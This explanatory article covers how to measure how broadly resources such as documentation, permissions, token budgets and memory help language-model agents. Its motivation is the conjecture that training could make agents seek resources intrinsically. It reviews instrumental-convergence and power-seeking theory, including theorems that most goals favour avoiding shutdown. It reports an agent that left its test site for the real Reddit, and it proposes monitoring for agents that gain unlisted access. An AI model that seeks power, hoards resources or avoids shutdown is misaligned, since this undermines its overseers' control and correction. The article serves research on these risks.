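# How to measure how broadly a resource helps AI agents across many tasks

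## Resources that help with many tasks, and why one would measure them

In AI research, a resource is anything an agent can have more or less of that may help it finish a task. Some resources help with only one kind of work, such as a French dictionary for translating from French. Others help with almost any task, as money does for people. Convergent usefulness is the degree to which a resource helps with many different tasks or goals. One can measure it by having an agent attempt a varied set of tasks with and without the resource and comparing the scores.

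Four types of resource are easy to give to an agent or withhold: information, permissions, compute and memory. Information might be the documentation of a software library the agent has to work with. Permissions include write access to a folder, which lets the agent change files it could otherwise only read. Compute, or computing time, is often set by a token budget, which caps how much text the agent may produce (a token is a word or a piece of one). Memory can be as simple as notes the agent makes in one session and reads at the start of the next. The name of a resource is a poor guide to how broadly it helps. Write access may not help at all if the tasks only involve answering questions, even though it sounds more general than the manual for a single library.

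Measuring how broadly a resource helps agents is useful to anyone who runs them, since compute costs money and permissions carry risks. The more pressing reason to measure it is the conjecture that training may lead agents to seek broadly useful resources for their own sake, even where those resources don't help.

### Agents, episodes and rewards

A language-model agent is a language model (a program that produces text) connected to software that lets it act. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the result as text, and this repeats until the agent declares the job finished or runs out of budget. A task is a job together with a way of judging the result, such as repairing a program until its tests pass. An episode is one attempt at a task from start to finish. The reward is the number that scores an episode, such as 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they do not. The policy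 is the agent's rule for choosing its next action based on what it has seen so far. This rule is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) assumes that training has two main stages. Developers first train the model to predict data, mostly text, and then apply reinforcement learning on a wide range of computer tasks. Reinforcement learning repeatedly strengthens whatever preceded reward. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes this as a loop in which the agent attempts a task, and the training process scores the attempt and adjusts the weights to make a higher score more likely next time.

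If an agent opens the manual, runs a pointless command and then fixes the bug, a single training update may strengthen all three actions. The pointless command becomes rarer only over many episodes, because it turns up about as often before failure as before success. The actions an agent keeps using therefore depend on which tasks it practises and how often. The training mixture is the set of task types and the share of training each type gets.

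### The instrumental convergence thesis

The idea that some things are useful for almost any goal is older than language-model agents. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include drives to acquire resources and to use them efficiently.

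Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, turned this into a general thesis. A final or terminal goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar instrumental goals, because these help them achieve their final ones. For example, an agent built to cure a disease and an agent built to win at chess have different final goals, but both could benefit from more computers.

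In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) give money as an example of something that helps with many goals, and contrast it with physical restraint, which leaves a person able to pursue hardly any. They formalize this idea with a quantity called POWER, which averages, over many reward functions, how well an agent could do from a given situation. Their theorems concern optimal policies, the best possible ones for a given reward function, and they leave extending the results to policies produced by real training for later work.

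It is a large step from saying that a resource is useful for many goals to saying that agents will pursue it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out that Bostrom's wording joins two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. An agent with several goals need not pursue whatever serves one of them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. He wants a much stronger argument still before anyone concludes that agents would pursue power to the point of catastrophe, which is a far larger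 claim than that they would seek folder permissions.

Even the claim about usefulness has critics. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow used decision theory, the formal study of choice, to ask what an agent with randomly selected desires would do. He did not conclude that it would be more likely than not to choose to acquire resources. One critic replied that Gallow's models contained no action resembling resource acquisition, which helps an agent by improving its later position. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) argued that the thesis has at least some truth when applied to power, but may have little predictive value, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals.

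For trained agents, experimenters can avoid part of this dispute. Developers know which tasks they train on, so experimenters can test whether a resource raises reward on those tasks without defining the space of all possible goals or deciding how to sample from it.

### How a means might become an end

The thesis only requires an agent to seek resources for their use, as when it gets money in order to spend it. The conjecture is that reinforcement learning may produce an agent that seeks money whether or not it has a use for it.

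Some actions help with only one kind of task. Looking things up in the tax code, for example, precedes reward on tax questions, so training strengthens it there. It wastes time on the other training tasks, so training weakens it on those, and the resulting policy consults the tax code when the question is about tax. Other actions, such as obtaining more compute, help with nearly every kind of task, so training strengthens them nearly everywhere. A policy that obtains compute only when the task calls for it and a policy that always obtains compute will behave almost identically during training and receive almost the same reward. If the learner ends up with the simpler rule of always obtaining compute, it will do so regardless of the task.

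The pressure to discriminate, by getting a resource only where it helps, weakens as the resource helps in a larger share of training. Suppose that getting the resource always lowers the agent's reward by *c*, through lost steps, and raises it by *u* on the tasks where the resource helps, which make up a share *p* of training. Compared with never getting the resource, always getting it changes the average reward per episode by *pu* − *c*, and getting it only where it helps changes it by *p*(*u* − *c*). The advantage of discriminating is therefore *c*(1 − *p*). If *c* is 0.05, that advantage is 0.045 per episode for a resource that helps in a tenth of training and 0.005 for one that helps in nine tenths. This illustration ignores how easily the agent can tell one kind of task from another, which a language model may do very easily, and even a small advantage can affect what the agent learns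 over a long enough training run.

Money is a human parallel. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) describes it as a secondary reward, which gets its value from learned association with primary rewards such as food and water. Some people keep accumulating money when they have nothing left to buy. The AI Safety Book uses the term "intrinsification" for the general process by which an agent comes to value conditions that often coincide with its success, whatever its original goal was.

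Ngo and colleagues make the most direct case, starting from the heuristic that a policy is more likely, all else equal, to learn the goals that correlate most consistently with reward. Many real-world tasks require acquiring resources, so training could keep reinforcing a goal of acquiring them. They think it no coincidence that resource acquisition is also a convergent instrumental goal, because whatever contributes to reward on many training tasks will probably be useful afterwards for roughly the same reasons. An earlier report of the same name, *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, argues that the goals that generalize most robustly are likely to be those that training strongly reinforced across a broad range of environments. Repetition seems to matter in at least one set of experiments, reported in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*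 (2026), where repeating a feature of the goal made agents value it more.

The correlation with reward does not have to be perfect. In an endnote, however, Ngo and colleagues allow that a policy might learn a goal along with narrow exceptions for the few cases where the correlation fails. This matters because those are the cases where an experimenter would look for an agent seeking a useless resource.

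Alex Turner, who led the work on POWER, reached a similar view in *Intrinsic power seeking*. He argues that many tasks involve seeking power, so training an agent to complete them will reinforce the parts of its network responsible for seeking power. He sees a decent chance that those parts will lead the AI to seek power for its own benefit, ahead of or alongside the user's. Kokotajlo considers knowledge, power and resources as possible terminal goals, and imagines agents with a drive to accumulate, a curiosity drive, or some analogue of boredom. He and two colleagues gave probabilities of 50, 80 and 50 percent that such goals, or other proxies for reward, would feature prominently in a hypothetical future agent. These estimates cover both possibilities, so they don't give a probability for the conjecture alone.

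This is a conjecture, as its proponents acknowledge. Kokotajlo gives two reasons against it: convergent goals are rather specific compared with all the other proxies that would have earned reward in training, and the goals the developers intended would also have earned a good deal of reward.

Thorstad's doubt concerns the kind of learner. The standard example is a simple game-playing agent that learned to collect keys to open chests and, once keys were plentiful, kept collecting ones it had no use for. Thorstad accepts that such an agent may come to value keys. He thinks this is much less likely in a system that has learned from text on nearly every area of human knowledge, because any current language model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. He put the suggestion to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which rejected it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model's account of what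 it would do can differ from what it does after training. Ngo and colleagues had already argued that an optimization algorithm selects whichever goals give low training loss, with some bias toward simple ones, and that the model does not choose its goals by understanding what its developers want. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language-model agent was in fact influenced by a key that opened nothing.

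If the conjecture is right, the consequences could be worse than some wasted effort. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a simple example in which an agent produces highly undesirable outcomes because its reward function treats instrumental goals as terminal ones. In that example the confusion starts in the reward function, whereas under the conjecture it arises in the agent, even if the reward function is sound.

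### Useful, used, sought, wanted

Much of the argument over instrumental convergence conflates four claims that each need their own evidence: that a resource is useful, that an agent uses it, that an agent seeks it out, and that an agent wants it even where it is useless.

When an agent has to write a program with an unfamiliar library, the documentation is useful if the agent earns more reward with it than without it. But some agents will guess instead of opening the documentation. Uptake is the share of episodes in which an agent uses a resource that it already has. Low uptake can make a valuable resource look worthless, because the resource can't raise an agent's score if the agent doesn't use it.

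Acquisition covers the actions an agent takes to obtain a resource it did not start with, such as searching for the documentation or asking the user for write access. Acquiring a resource has downsides that possessing it does not, and it may conflict with other things the agent values, as Thorstad's bank example illustrates. Acquisition also depends on what the agent has practised. If developers give the agent the documentation in every training episode, the agent never fetches it before receiving a reward, so training cannot strengthen fetching, however useful the documentation is.

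Intrinsic pursuit means seeking a resource even where it does not help with the task. Saying that an agent "wants" the resource is shorthand for this behaviour and implies nothing about feelings or about what causes the behaviour. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* distinguishes policies that follow heuristics, going straight from situation to action, from policies that pursue goals by weighing the value of possible outcomes. An agent that opens manuals out of habit and an agent that values having manuals could behave the same way on many tests.

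Prudence makes it even harder to show that an agent seeks a resource for its own sake. A commenter on *Intrinsic power seeking* saw no difference between an intrinsic drive and an ordinary instrumental one. In the commenter's view, an agent that keeps some savings or buys a bit of spare compute with no particular use in mind is behaving sensibly, like a person buying insurance. According to the commenter's correspondent, Turner replied that he meant an agent that seeks power when no broader plan calls for it. The two drives look the same from the outside as long as the resource might conceivably be useful. Prudence does not explain the behavior if an agent seeks a resource that cannot help, has all the information it needs to know this, and must give something up to get it.

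## Choosing what to estimate

A resource can help on some tasks but not others, so measuring how broadly it helps requires estimating its effect on each task and then combining those estimates. The result depends on how one combines them and also on the agent, because the same resource may help one agent and be useless to another.

### Uplift, mean uplift and breadth

To measure a resource's effect on one task, experimenters run the task many times under two conditions that are otherwise identical. The agent has the resource in the grant condition and lacks it in the withhold condition. The uplift on task *i* is the difference in mean reward:

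*u*ᵢ = (mean reward in the grant condition) − (mean reward in the withhold condition)

If an agent repairs 62% of programs with a library's documentation and 50% without it, the uplift is 12 percentage points. Uplift can be negative, for example if a long manual distracts the agent from an easy task.

A task suite is the set of tasks on which experimenters test the resource. Each task gets a weight *w*ᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. For questions about training, the natural weight is the task's share of the training mixture. Mean uplift, *U*, is the weighted average of the uplifts. Breadth, *B*(*t*), is the total weight of the tasks on which uplift exceeds a threshold *t*:

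*U* = Σ *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ

*B*(*t*) = Σ *w*ᵢ, taken over the tasks with *u*ᵢ > *t*

Suppose a suite has ten equally weighted tasks. A manual adds 30 points on one task and nothing on the other nine, while a larger token budget adds 3 points on every task. Both resources have a mean uplift of 3 points. But if breadth is the share of tasks that improve by at least 1 point, the manual has a breadth of 10% and the token budget has a breadth of 100%.

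This difference matters for the conjecture about intrinsic pursuit because the pressure on an agent to be selective weakens as breadth grows. Suppose getting either resource reduces reward by 1 point. Always getting it then gains the agent 2 points per episode on average, and being selective would gain a further 0.9 points with the manual but nothing with the token budget. Mean uplift therefore determines whether a habit of always getting the resource increases average reward, and breadth determines how much reward the agent loses by getting it when it doesn't help.

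Breadth is defined only for a given threshold, and changing the threshold can reverse a ranking. At a threshold of 5 points, the manual still has a breadth of 10%, but the token budget's breadth drops to zero. One sensible threshold is the reward an agent gives up to get the resource, since a smaller uplift would leave it with less reward overall. Another option is to plot *B*(*t*) for every threshold from zero up. If no task has a negative uplift, the area under that curve equals the mean uplift (0.1 × 30 for the manual, 1 × 3 for the token budget), so the plot shows both breadth and mean uplift. If some uplifts are negative, the share of harmed tasks is worth reporting too. For example, a resource that adds 10 points on half the tasks and subtracts 10 on the other half has a mean uplift of zero, the same as a resource with no effect.

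Breadth is also more sensitive to noise than mean uplift. With 100 episodes per condition and a pass rate of about one half, the standard error of a single task's uplift is about 7 points, so a resource with no effect will exceed a 1-point threshold on roughly four tasks in ten by chance. These errors largely cancel in the mean uplift because some are positive and others negative. Estimating breadth therefore requires many episodes per task or a threshold well above the noise.

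Mean uplift depends on the units of reward. A game with scores in the thousands would dominate the average in a suite of pass-or-fail tasks, so evaluators should put all rewards on the same scale, such as 0 to 1, before averaging them.

### Fixed, retrained and ideal agents

The definition of uplift does not specify the agent. Experimenters can take one finished agent and run it in both conditions, with the same weights each time. They can train two agents, one with the resource and one without, and test each under the condition it trained in. Or they can ask about an ideal agent, meaning one that follows the best possible policy in each condition. If *V*ᵢ(*π*, grant) is the mean reward of policy *π* on task *i* in the grant condition, the three versions of uplift are:

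Fixed: *V*ᵢ(*π*, grant) − *V*ᵢ(*π*, withhold)

Retrained: *V*ᵢ(*π*₁, grant) − *V*ᵢ(*π*₀, withhold), where *π*₁ trained with the resource and *π*₀ without it

Ideal: max *V*ᵢ(*π*, grant) − max *V*ᵢ(*π*, withhold), with each maximum taken over all policies

Fixed-agent uplift and retrained uplift can differ a great deal. Suppose an agent that has never learned to consult documentation repairs 50% of programs without it and 52% with it, so the fixed-agent uplift is 2 points. After training with the documentation, the agent repairs 70%. A copy trained without it learns the library by trial and error and repairs 60%, so the retrained uplift is 10 points.

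The ideal uplift in this example may be zero, because the best possible policy for one particular repair job is to type out the correct repair immediately, which requires no documentation. Information and memory help an ideal agent only if the comparison is limited to policies that must act on what they can observe, across many jobs that look alike at the start. Permissions don't need this restriction, because they add actions that no policy could take without them. A real agent can do worse with a resource it is free to ignore, but an ideal agent cannot.

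The fixed-agent version takes by far the least work and is the most relevant to people who run an existing agent, but its result applies only to that agent. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) tested agents on the administration pages of a simulated online shop, where they first had to find a username and password on another page and log in. OpenAI's GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts when it could see its own previous step, and on none of 20 attempts when it could not. The smaller GPT-4o-mini failed to log in on all 182 attempts with the same one-step memory. One step of memory therefore raised GPT-4o's login rate by about 75 percentage points, but could not have raised GPT-4o-mini's. Although GPT-4o made only 20 attempts without memory, the gap is too large to be due to chance.

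Retraining measures how much better the finished agent would be if the resource were part of its training, which is useful to a developer. It requires one training run with the resource and one without, and preferably several of each, since runs with identical settings can produce different agents. The effect is the difference between the performance of *π*₁ with the resource and *π*₀ without it. Taking the resource away from *π*₁ instead measures how much that agent has come to rely on it. If an agent trained with documentation falls from 70% to 45% when it loses access, most of the 25-point drop reflects reliance that the agent trained without documentation never developed.

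The conjecture about training depends on how much the resource helps the agent during training. An early version of the agent may get nothing from a manual that a later version uses well, and reinforcement learning will probably do little to strengthen fetching the manual until having it raises reward. Experimenters with access to checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, can measure the fixed-agent uplift at several of them. This shows when the resource began to help, without a second training run.

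### POWER, the ideal-agent version

Turner and colleagues define POWER, their average over goals of how well an ideal agent could do, for a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions. A reward function *R* gives each state a number, and the agent collects that number whenever it is in the state. The discount rate *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. If *γ* is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its value and a reward two steps away for 0.81. The definition is:

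POWER(*s*, *γ*) = [(1 − *γ*)/*γ*] × E[*V*(*s*, *R*) − *R*(*s*)]

*s* is the state the agent starts from. *V*(*s*, *R*) is the largest total discounted reward any policy could collect from *s* under the reward function *R*. *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* at the start, which the definition subtracts because the agent doesn't control where it starts. E is the average over reward functions drawn from some distribution of goals.

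The factor (1 − *γ*)/*γ* turns a total into a figure per step. An agent that earned 1 on every step after the first would collect *γ* + *γ*² + *γ*³ + …, which equals *γ*/(1 − *γ*), and multiplying by the factor gives 1. Without the factor, the total would tend to grow without limit as *γ* approached 1.

Turner and colleagues illustrate the definition by giving each state an independent random reward, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end stays there forever and collects that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so the dead end has a POWER of 1/2. In another state, the agent can either stay put or move to a neighbouring state and stay there. Its best policy is to settle in whichever of the two has the higher reward. The chance that both rewards are below *x* is *x*², so the larger one has probability density 2*x*. Its average is the integral of 2*x*² from 0 to 1, which gives this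 state a POWER of 2/3.

By the same reasoning, *k* lasting options give a POWER of *k*/(*k* + 1), so a third option raises POWER to 3/4 and each further option adds less. An option also adds less if the agent cannot keep it. For example, if the agent can be in the neighbouring state only every other step, POWER is (2/3 + *γ*/2)/(1 + *γ*), which is close to 2/3 for a very short-sighted agent and close to 7/12 for a very patient one.

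The difference in POWER between having a resource and lacking it is the mean uplift for an ideal agent, with the distribution of goals in place of the task weights. If write access turns the dead end into the state with two options, the mean uplift is 2/3 − 1/2, or 1/6. POWER does not measure breadth, but we can calculate it in this example. The new option beats the old one for half of all goals, and beats it by more than 0.1 for about 40% of all goals.

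Averages and shares can even rank options in opposite orders. Turner and colleagues built an environment where an agent chooses between states with POWER 3/4 and 2/3. Going to the higher-POWER state is optimal for only a third of uniformly random reward functions, because for most of them it is a detour. Similarly, a resource could have a high average value and still not be worth a trip for most goals.

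POWER also depends on the distribution of goals. If every goal rewards only the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. This is a problem for someone reasoning about unknown future agents, who has to choose a distribution with little evidence. It is less of a problem for a trained agent, because its developers know which tasks it trained on and can average over those.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER can be misleading because real agents fall short of the ideal. Some policy picks the winning lottery numbers, but it would be strange to say that a ticket buyer therefore has the power to win. They therefore replace the best policy for each goal with the policy that a particular agent would actually follow. In their example, turning left leads to two final states that are easy to reach. Turning right leads to three, but two of those each require one exact action out of an astronomically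 large number. With uniform rewards, the left turn is worth 2/3 to both an ideal agent and a realistic one. The right turn is worth 3/4 to the ideal agent but only 1/2 to the realistic one, which will find just one of the three states. The ideal agent should turn right and the realistic agent should turn left, so measuring with an ideal agent could rank two resources in the wrong order for the agent that will use them.

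### What holds for most reward functions

Turner and colleagues wanted a result that did not depend on choosing one distribution of goals, so they took any reward function and considered every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. For example, suppose an agent at a fork can turn left to a dead end, or right to a place from which it can settle in either of two states. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three final states. The 3 is at the dead end in two of them and on the right in the other four, so a sufficiently patient agent should turn right in four of the six cases. The same is true for any three different rewards.

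The general theorem concerns two states where the options available from one include a copy of the options available from the other, allowing for relabelling. For any starting distribution of goals, the state with more options has more POWER under at least as many reassignments as the other state does. The proof shows that swapping certain rewards turns each reassignment that favours the smaller set into a distinct one that favours the larger set. A companion result shows that, under some further conditions, moving towards the larger set also tends to be optimal. Since models often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, most reassignments favour avoiding it, at least for agents that maximize long-run average reward. The same is true of dying in Pac-Man, even though most reward functions look nothing like the game's score.

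The theorem adds little in the simplest case, where an agent is just given a permission. An agent with write access can still do everything it could do without it, so for an ideal agent the permission cannot hurt under any goal, not just most. The theorem is useful only when an agent must choose between different sets of options, such as spending its time obtaining write access or doing the task.

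"Most" here means most reassignments, each counted equally. Turner and colleagues point out that some are likelier than others in practice, because designers try to specify good reward functions. Thorstad argues this point much more forcefully, using the example that he would help an old lady across the street and would never rob her. Listing more crimes he might commit against her raises the share of reassigned values that favour crime, but does not make him more likely to commit one. An agent acts on the values it has, and how likely it was to end up with different ones depends on how it learned them, a process the model leaves out.

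Thorstad's other example, Dreamland, replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. The agent can move among these states but never leave the network. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most reassignments favour entering it. If that prediction is sound, offering agents a Dreamland is an easy way to get them to retire. If it isn't, presumably because a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, then counting states was not a good guide to behaviour. A task suite has the same weakness, since forty near-identical file-editing tasks will make write access look broadly useful unless the weights reflect how much of training such tasks make up.

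Researchers have tried to extend the result to less idealized agents. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider all the goals that would have produced the agent's behaviour in training. For example, an agent that learned a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level might have the goal of reaching the coin or the goal of reaching the end. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. They find that if there are *n* suitable states that the agent could reach and keep returning to, *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown, or 90% if there are nine such states.

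Krakovna and Kramar openly state their strong assumptions. They assume that the agent learns a goal picked at random from the compatible set, that rewards are never negative, that the agent is patient, and that it cannot get from the new situation to any state it visited in training. Much of the argument depends on this last assumption, since it means that the training data doesn't constrain the rewards in the new situation. Experimenters who test a resource on the tasks an agent trained on are in nearly the opposite position.

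*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the theorems to many decision procedures that need not be optimal, provided that changing their parameters can redirect them from one outcome to another. It also shows that the tendency to seek power gets stronger as the power at stake increases. This fits Tarsney's view that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour better when agents have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power. Notes from a previous session or a bigger token budget give an agent far less power than that, so there is little alternative to measuring how broadly such ordinary resources help.

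### Empowerment, a measure without goals

Unlike uplift and POWER, empowerment doesn't need rewards. It measures how much an agent's actions influence what happens later, using mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose an agent is equally likely to go through any of four doors. If each door leads to a different room, knowing which door it chose gives 2 bits of information about which room it will be in. If all four lead to the same room, knowing the door gives 0 bits.

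In its classic form, empowerment is the largest mutual information that any pattern of actions could achieve, which makes it an ideal-agent measure. Song and colleagues use a fixed-agent version that they call effective empowerment. It is the average, over the states the agent actually visits, of the mutual information between its action *a* in state *s* and a later state *s′*:

*I*(*a*; *s′* | *s*) = E[log₂ (P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) / P(*s′* | *s*))]

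The fraction compares the probability of the later state *s′* given the current state *s* and the action with its probability given *s* alone. The number of steps between *s* and *s′* is random, and the discount rate determines how large it tends to be.

The fixed-agent version gives a score of zero to any agent that always does the same thing in a given state, however effective its action is, because the action is already certain and the later state can add no information about it. Song and colleagues gave their agents many different goals, which made the agents' actions vary. Their estimator doesn't use those goals or the rewards as input, but its result could still depend on which goals were chosen.

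In a small world, one can estimate empowerment by counting how often each action leads to each later state. Counting fails on text because it treats different descriptions of the same state, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2", as different states. Song and colleagues built an estimator called EELMA to avoid this problem. It uses a language model to convert observations and actions into vectors, which are lists of numbers that tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings. Two scoring functions then learn to distinguish the observation that actually came later from others taken at random from the data. The first uses only the current observation, and the second also uses the action. The second score minus the first, averaged over the data, shows how much the action adds to the prediction.

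The subtraction is only approximately right. Training each scoring function gives a lower bound on a mutual information, but the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound on the true difference, and Song and colleagues note that some bias can remain. This bias shows up as negative estimates, since true empowerment is never negative.

EELMA was checked against direct counting in two small games, navigation on a five-by-five grid (with three layouts of boxes) and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with four disks. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of estimates was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means they rank in the same order and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. When a language model reworded the observations, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits on the grid and 0.13 bits on the puzzle, compared with 0.30 and 0.44 bits for counting. EELMA seems to estimate empowerment well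 in small worlds.

Empowerment also changed with the agent's resources in these games. Giving the agent a record of its last three steps instead of none raised empowerment on the puzzle from roughly 0.3 to 0.4 bits, and average reward rose too. Removing the instruction to reason before acting cut empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits on the puzzle.

The link to reward is weaker in more realistic settings. On WebArena, a benchmark where agents complete tasks on simulated websites, the correlation between empowerment and reward was 0.39 across 16 combinations of four models and four sites. On tau-bench, where agents handle customer-service requests with software tools, it was 0.71 across six combinations of three models and two kinds of business. These samples are too small to establish much. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a Spearman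 correlation has to reach about 0.5 with 16 independent points, or about 0.89 with six, and results that share a model or a site are not independent. Song and colleagues present the tau-bench figure as only descriptive. On WebArena, empowerment still correlated with reward more strongly than the simpler measures they tried, such as the variety of pages visited, whose correlations were 0.16 or lower.

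The cases where empowerment failed to track reward are more informative than the averages, because they show how a resource could raise empowerment without being useful. On the WebArena shopping site, empowerment had no clear relation to reward, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices and every agent could already navigate the site. On the simulated copy of Reddit, the model Qwen2.5-32B went to outside websites, often the real Reddit, in 43 of 106 episodes, which gave it high empowerment but didn't help with its tasks. In the retail half of tau-bench, where the models passed only 3 to 7% of tasks, the smaller models made up invalid commands and got back a wide variety of error messages. Their empowerment was high because their actions did influence what they saw next.

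Song and colleagues adapt a theoretical result from earlier work that links empowerment to reward. It assumes that the agent can reach every state, that it favours actions with higher expected reward, and that rewards are spread uniformly at random over states. If the agent is also very patient, high empowerment guarantees a certain level of average reward, although the "reward" in the formula includes a bonus for varied behaviour. Real task suites are far from meeting the assumption of uniform rewards. For example, nearly all the pages on a shopping site are irrelevant to any given errand.

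Turner and colleagues raise a different objection, that empowerment can fail to capture control even where goals are not the issue. Classic empowerment looks a fixed number of steps ahead, and they give an environment where its value alternates depending on whether that number is odd or even. They also compare two environments that have equal empowerment for every number of steps. The agent can choose an intermediate stop and a final destination independently in only one of them, so it has more control there. POWER reflects this difference because some goals reward particular combinations of stop and destination. They acknowledge that using whole paths instead of single later states could repair empowerment. The effective empowerment of Song and colleagues avoids the odd-or-even problem by averaging over many numbers of steps, but it still depends on one later state at a time.

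### Matching the quantity to the purpose

Someone deciding whether to give a resource to an existing agent needs to compare the fixed-agent mean uplift, weighted by the jobs the agent will do, with the cost of the resource. Breadth then helps them decide whether to grant the resource by default or only for certain jobs. A developer planning the next training run needs the mean uplift for a retrained agent, and must pay for the retraining required to measure it.

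POWER is most useful for reasoning about agents that do not exist yet, and for environments small enough that the best policies can be computed. It can also show that a resource would help even an ideal agent very little, provided the model matches what a real agent can observe.

Empowerment makes sense when there is no reward to measure, and perhaps for monitoring. In the online shop with the login page, estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits for typing valid credentials and −0.09 for typing invalid ones. The estimator was not given any information that logging in was important, which suggests it could flag an agent gaining access that nobody had thought to list in advance. However, most of the evidence comes from passwords, as the difference for usernames alone was not statistically significant.

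To test whether broad usefulness leads an agent to pursue a resource intrinsically, the best choice is to estimate both mean uplift and breadth over the training mixture, using the agent at successive checkpoints. Measuring these for an ideal agent would be a poor substitute, because training strengthens whatever preceded reward for the actual agent, including its blind spots.

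## Granting and withholding information, permissions and memory

When an agent either has a resource or lacks it, most of the work in estimating fixed-agent uplift is removing the resource completely without changing anything else.

Logs of ordinary use can't replace the withhold condition. *How to "train" a surgeon?* (2026) tests agents on understanding surgical scenes. On its spatial recognition tasks, agents called a tool named "perceive" in 66.2% of the 71 successful episodes and 81.9% of the 1,129 failed ones. Agents may call the tool more often on scenes that are hard to make out, where they would have failed anyway, so the difference doesn't show that the tool does harm. *How to "train" a surgeon?* describes such rates as associations that don't isolate the effect of a tool call.

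### The two-condition procedure

1. Fix the agent: the model version, its settings and instructions, its other tools, its token budget, the rule for stopping and the grader.
2. Write down exactly what the withhold condition lacks, and check that the agent cannot get it some other way.
3. Run every task several times in each condition from the same starting state. Alternate the conditions, so that a change in a website or a hosted model affects both.
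4. Score the final state of the environment, such as whether the tests pass or the right item is in the basket.
5. Subtract within each task, then average the differences.

An agent's claim to have finished is a poor substitute for checking the final state. A grade based on the whole transcript is also a poor substitute, since the grader may give credit for consulting the manual.

Subtracting within each task matters because tasks can differ in difficulty by far more than any resource helps. Suppose an agent's success rates across tasks average 50%, with a standard deviation of 30 points. If both conditions use the same 100 tasks, with five runs per task in each condition, the 95% margin of error on mean uplift is about ±5 points. If each condition uses a different set of 100 tasks, the margin is about ±10 points, because one set may happen to be harder.

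*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording, for each task, whether the agent used the resource in the grant condition and whether it could have reached it by another path in the withhold condition. It describes a task that seemed well suited to testing a particular tool, but the agent worked for 41 turns without calling it. The evaluators removed the task from the comparison because the two conditions amounted to the same treatment. Removing such tasks makes sense when measuring how much a tool helps when agents use it. But a measure of breadth should count a task as zero if the agent has no use for the tool, because leaving out the zeros would make almost any resource look broadly useful.

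### Placebo controls

Granting a resource usually changes something else as well. Manuals, notes from earlier sessions and descriptions of extra tools all lengthen the prompt, which is the text the model reads before it acts. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes how a model focuses less well on any single item as the prompt grows, and how it recalls the middle of a long text less reliably than the beginning or end. Removing an agent's memory therefore also shortens the prompt, which can make it easier for the model to use the text that remains.

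A placebo control is a third condition, in which the agent gets something that resembles the resource but cannot help. For a manual, this could be an equally long manual for a library the task does not use. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks with its notes, 52% without them, and 48% with irrelevant notes of the same length. The uplift is 8 points, made up of a 12-point gain from the content of the notes and a 4-point loss from their length.

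The result depends on the placebo. Random characters are easy to ignore, so they may understate how much added length hurts performance. Notes from a very similar task may mislead the agent, which would exaggerate the value of the real notes. A reasonable compromise is to give the agent notes it wrote for an unrelated task, which keeps the style and length the same. For a permission, the equivalent is a harmless extra permission, such as write access to an empty folder.

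The uplift is still the plain difference between the grant and withhold conditions, because an agent given notes in training or in use has to read them too. The placebo only helps explain that difference.

### Information: other routes and prior knowledge

To test an agent without a piece of information, experimenters have to remove every copy the agent could reach, whether in the prompt, in its files, on the web or behind a search tool. Removing one copy may change very little. *AutoformBench* (2026) tests agents on advanced mathematics in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The agents can search Lean's main library, Mathlib, with a tool called Loogle. When the experimenters removed Loogle, success rates stayed close to those of three runs with every tool, because the agents could still search the library's files. Removing the interactive Lean session, which lets an agent try code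 and see the errors, also made little difference. The agents could apparently get much of the same feedback by building the project.

Loogle's uplift is therefore close to zero in this setting, even though the uplift from being able to search the library at all may be large. Both are valid measures, but the smaller one is relevant to an agent that always has file search during training, because Loogle adds little to that agent's reward. Measuring the combined uplift of Loogle and file search requires further conditions in which the agent has neither.

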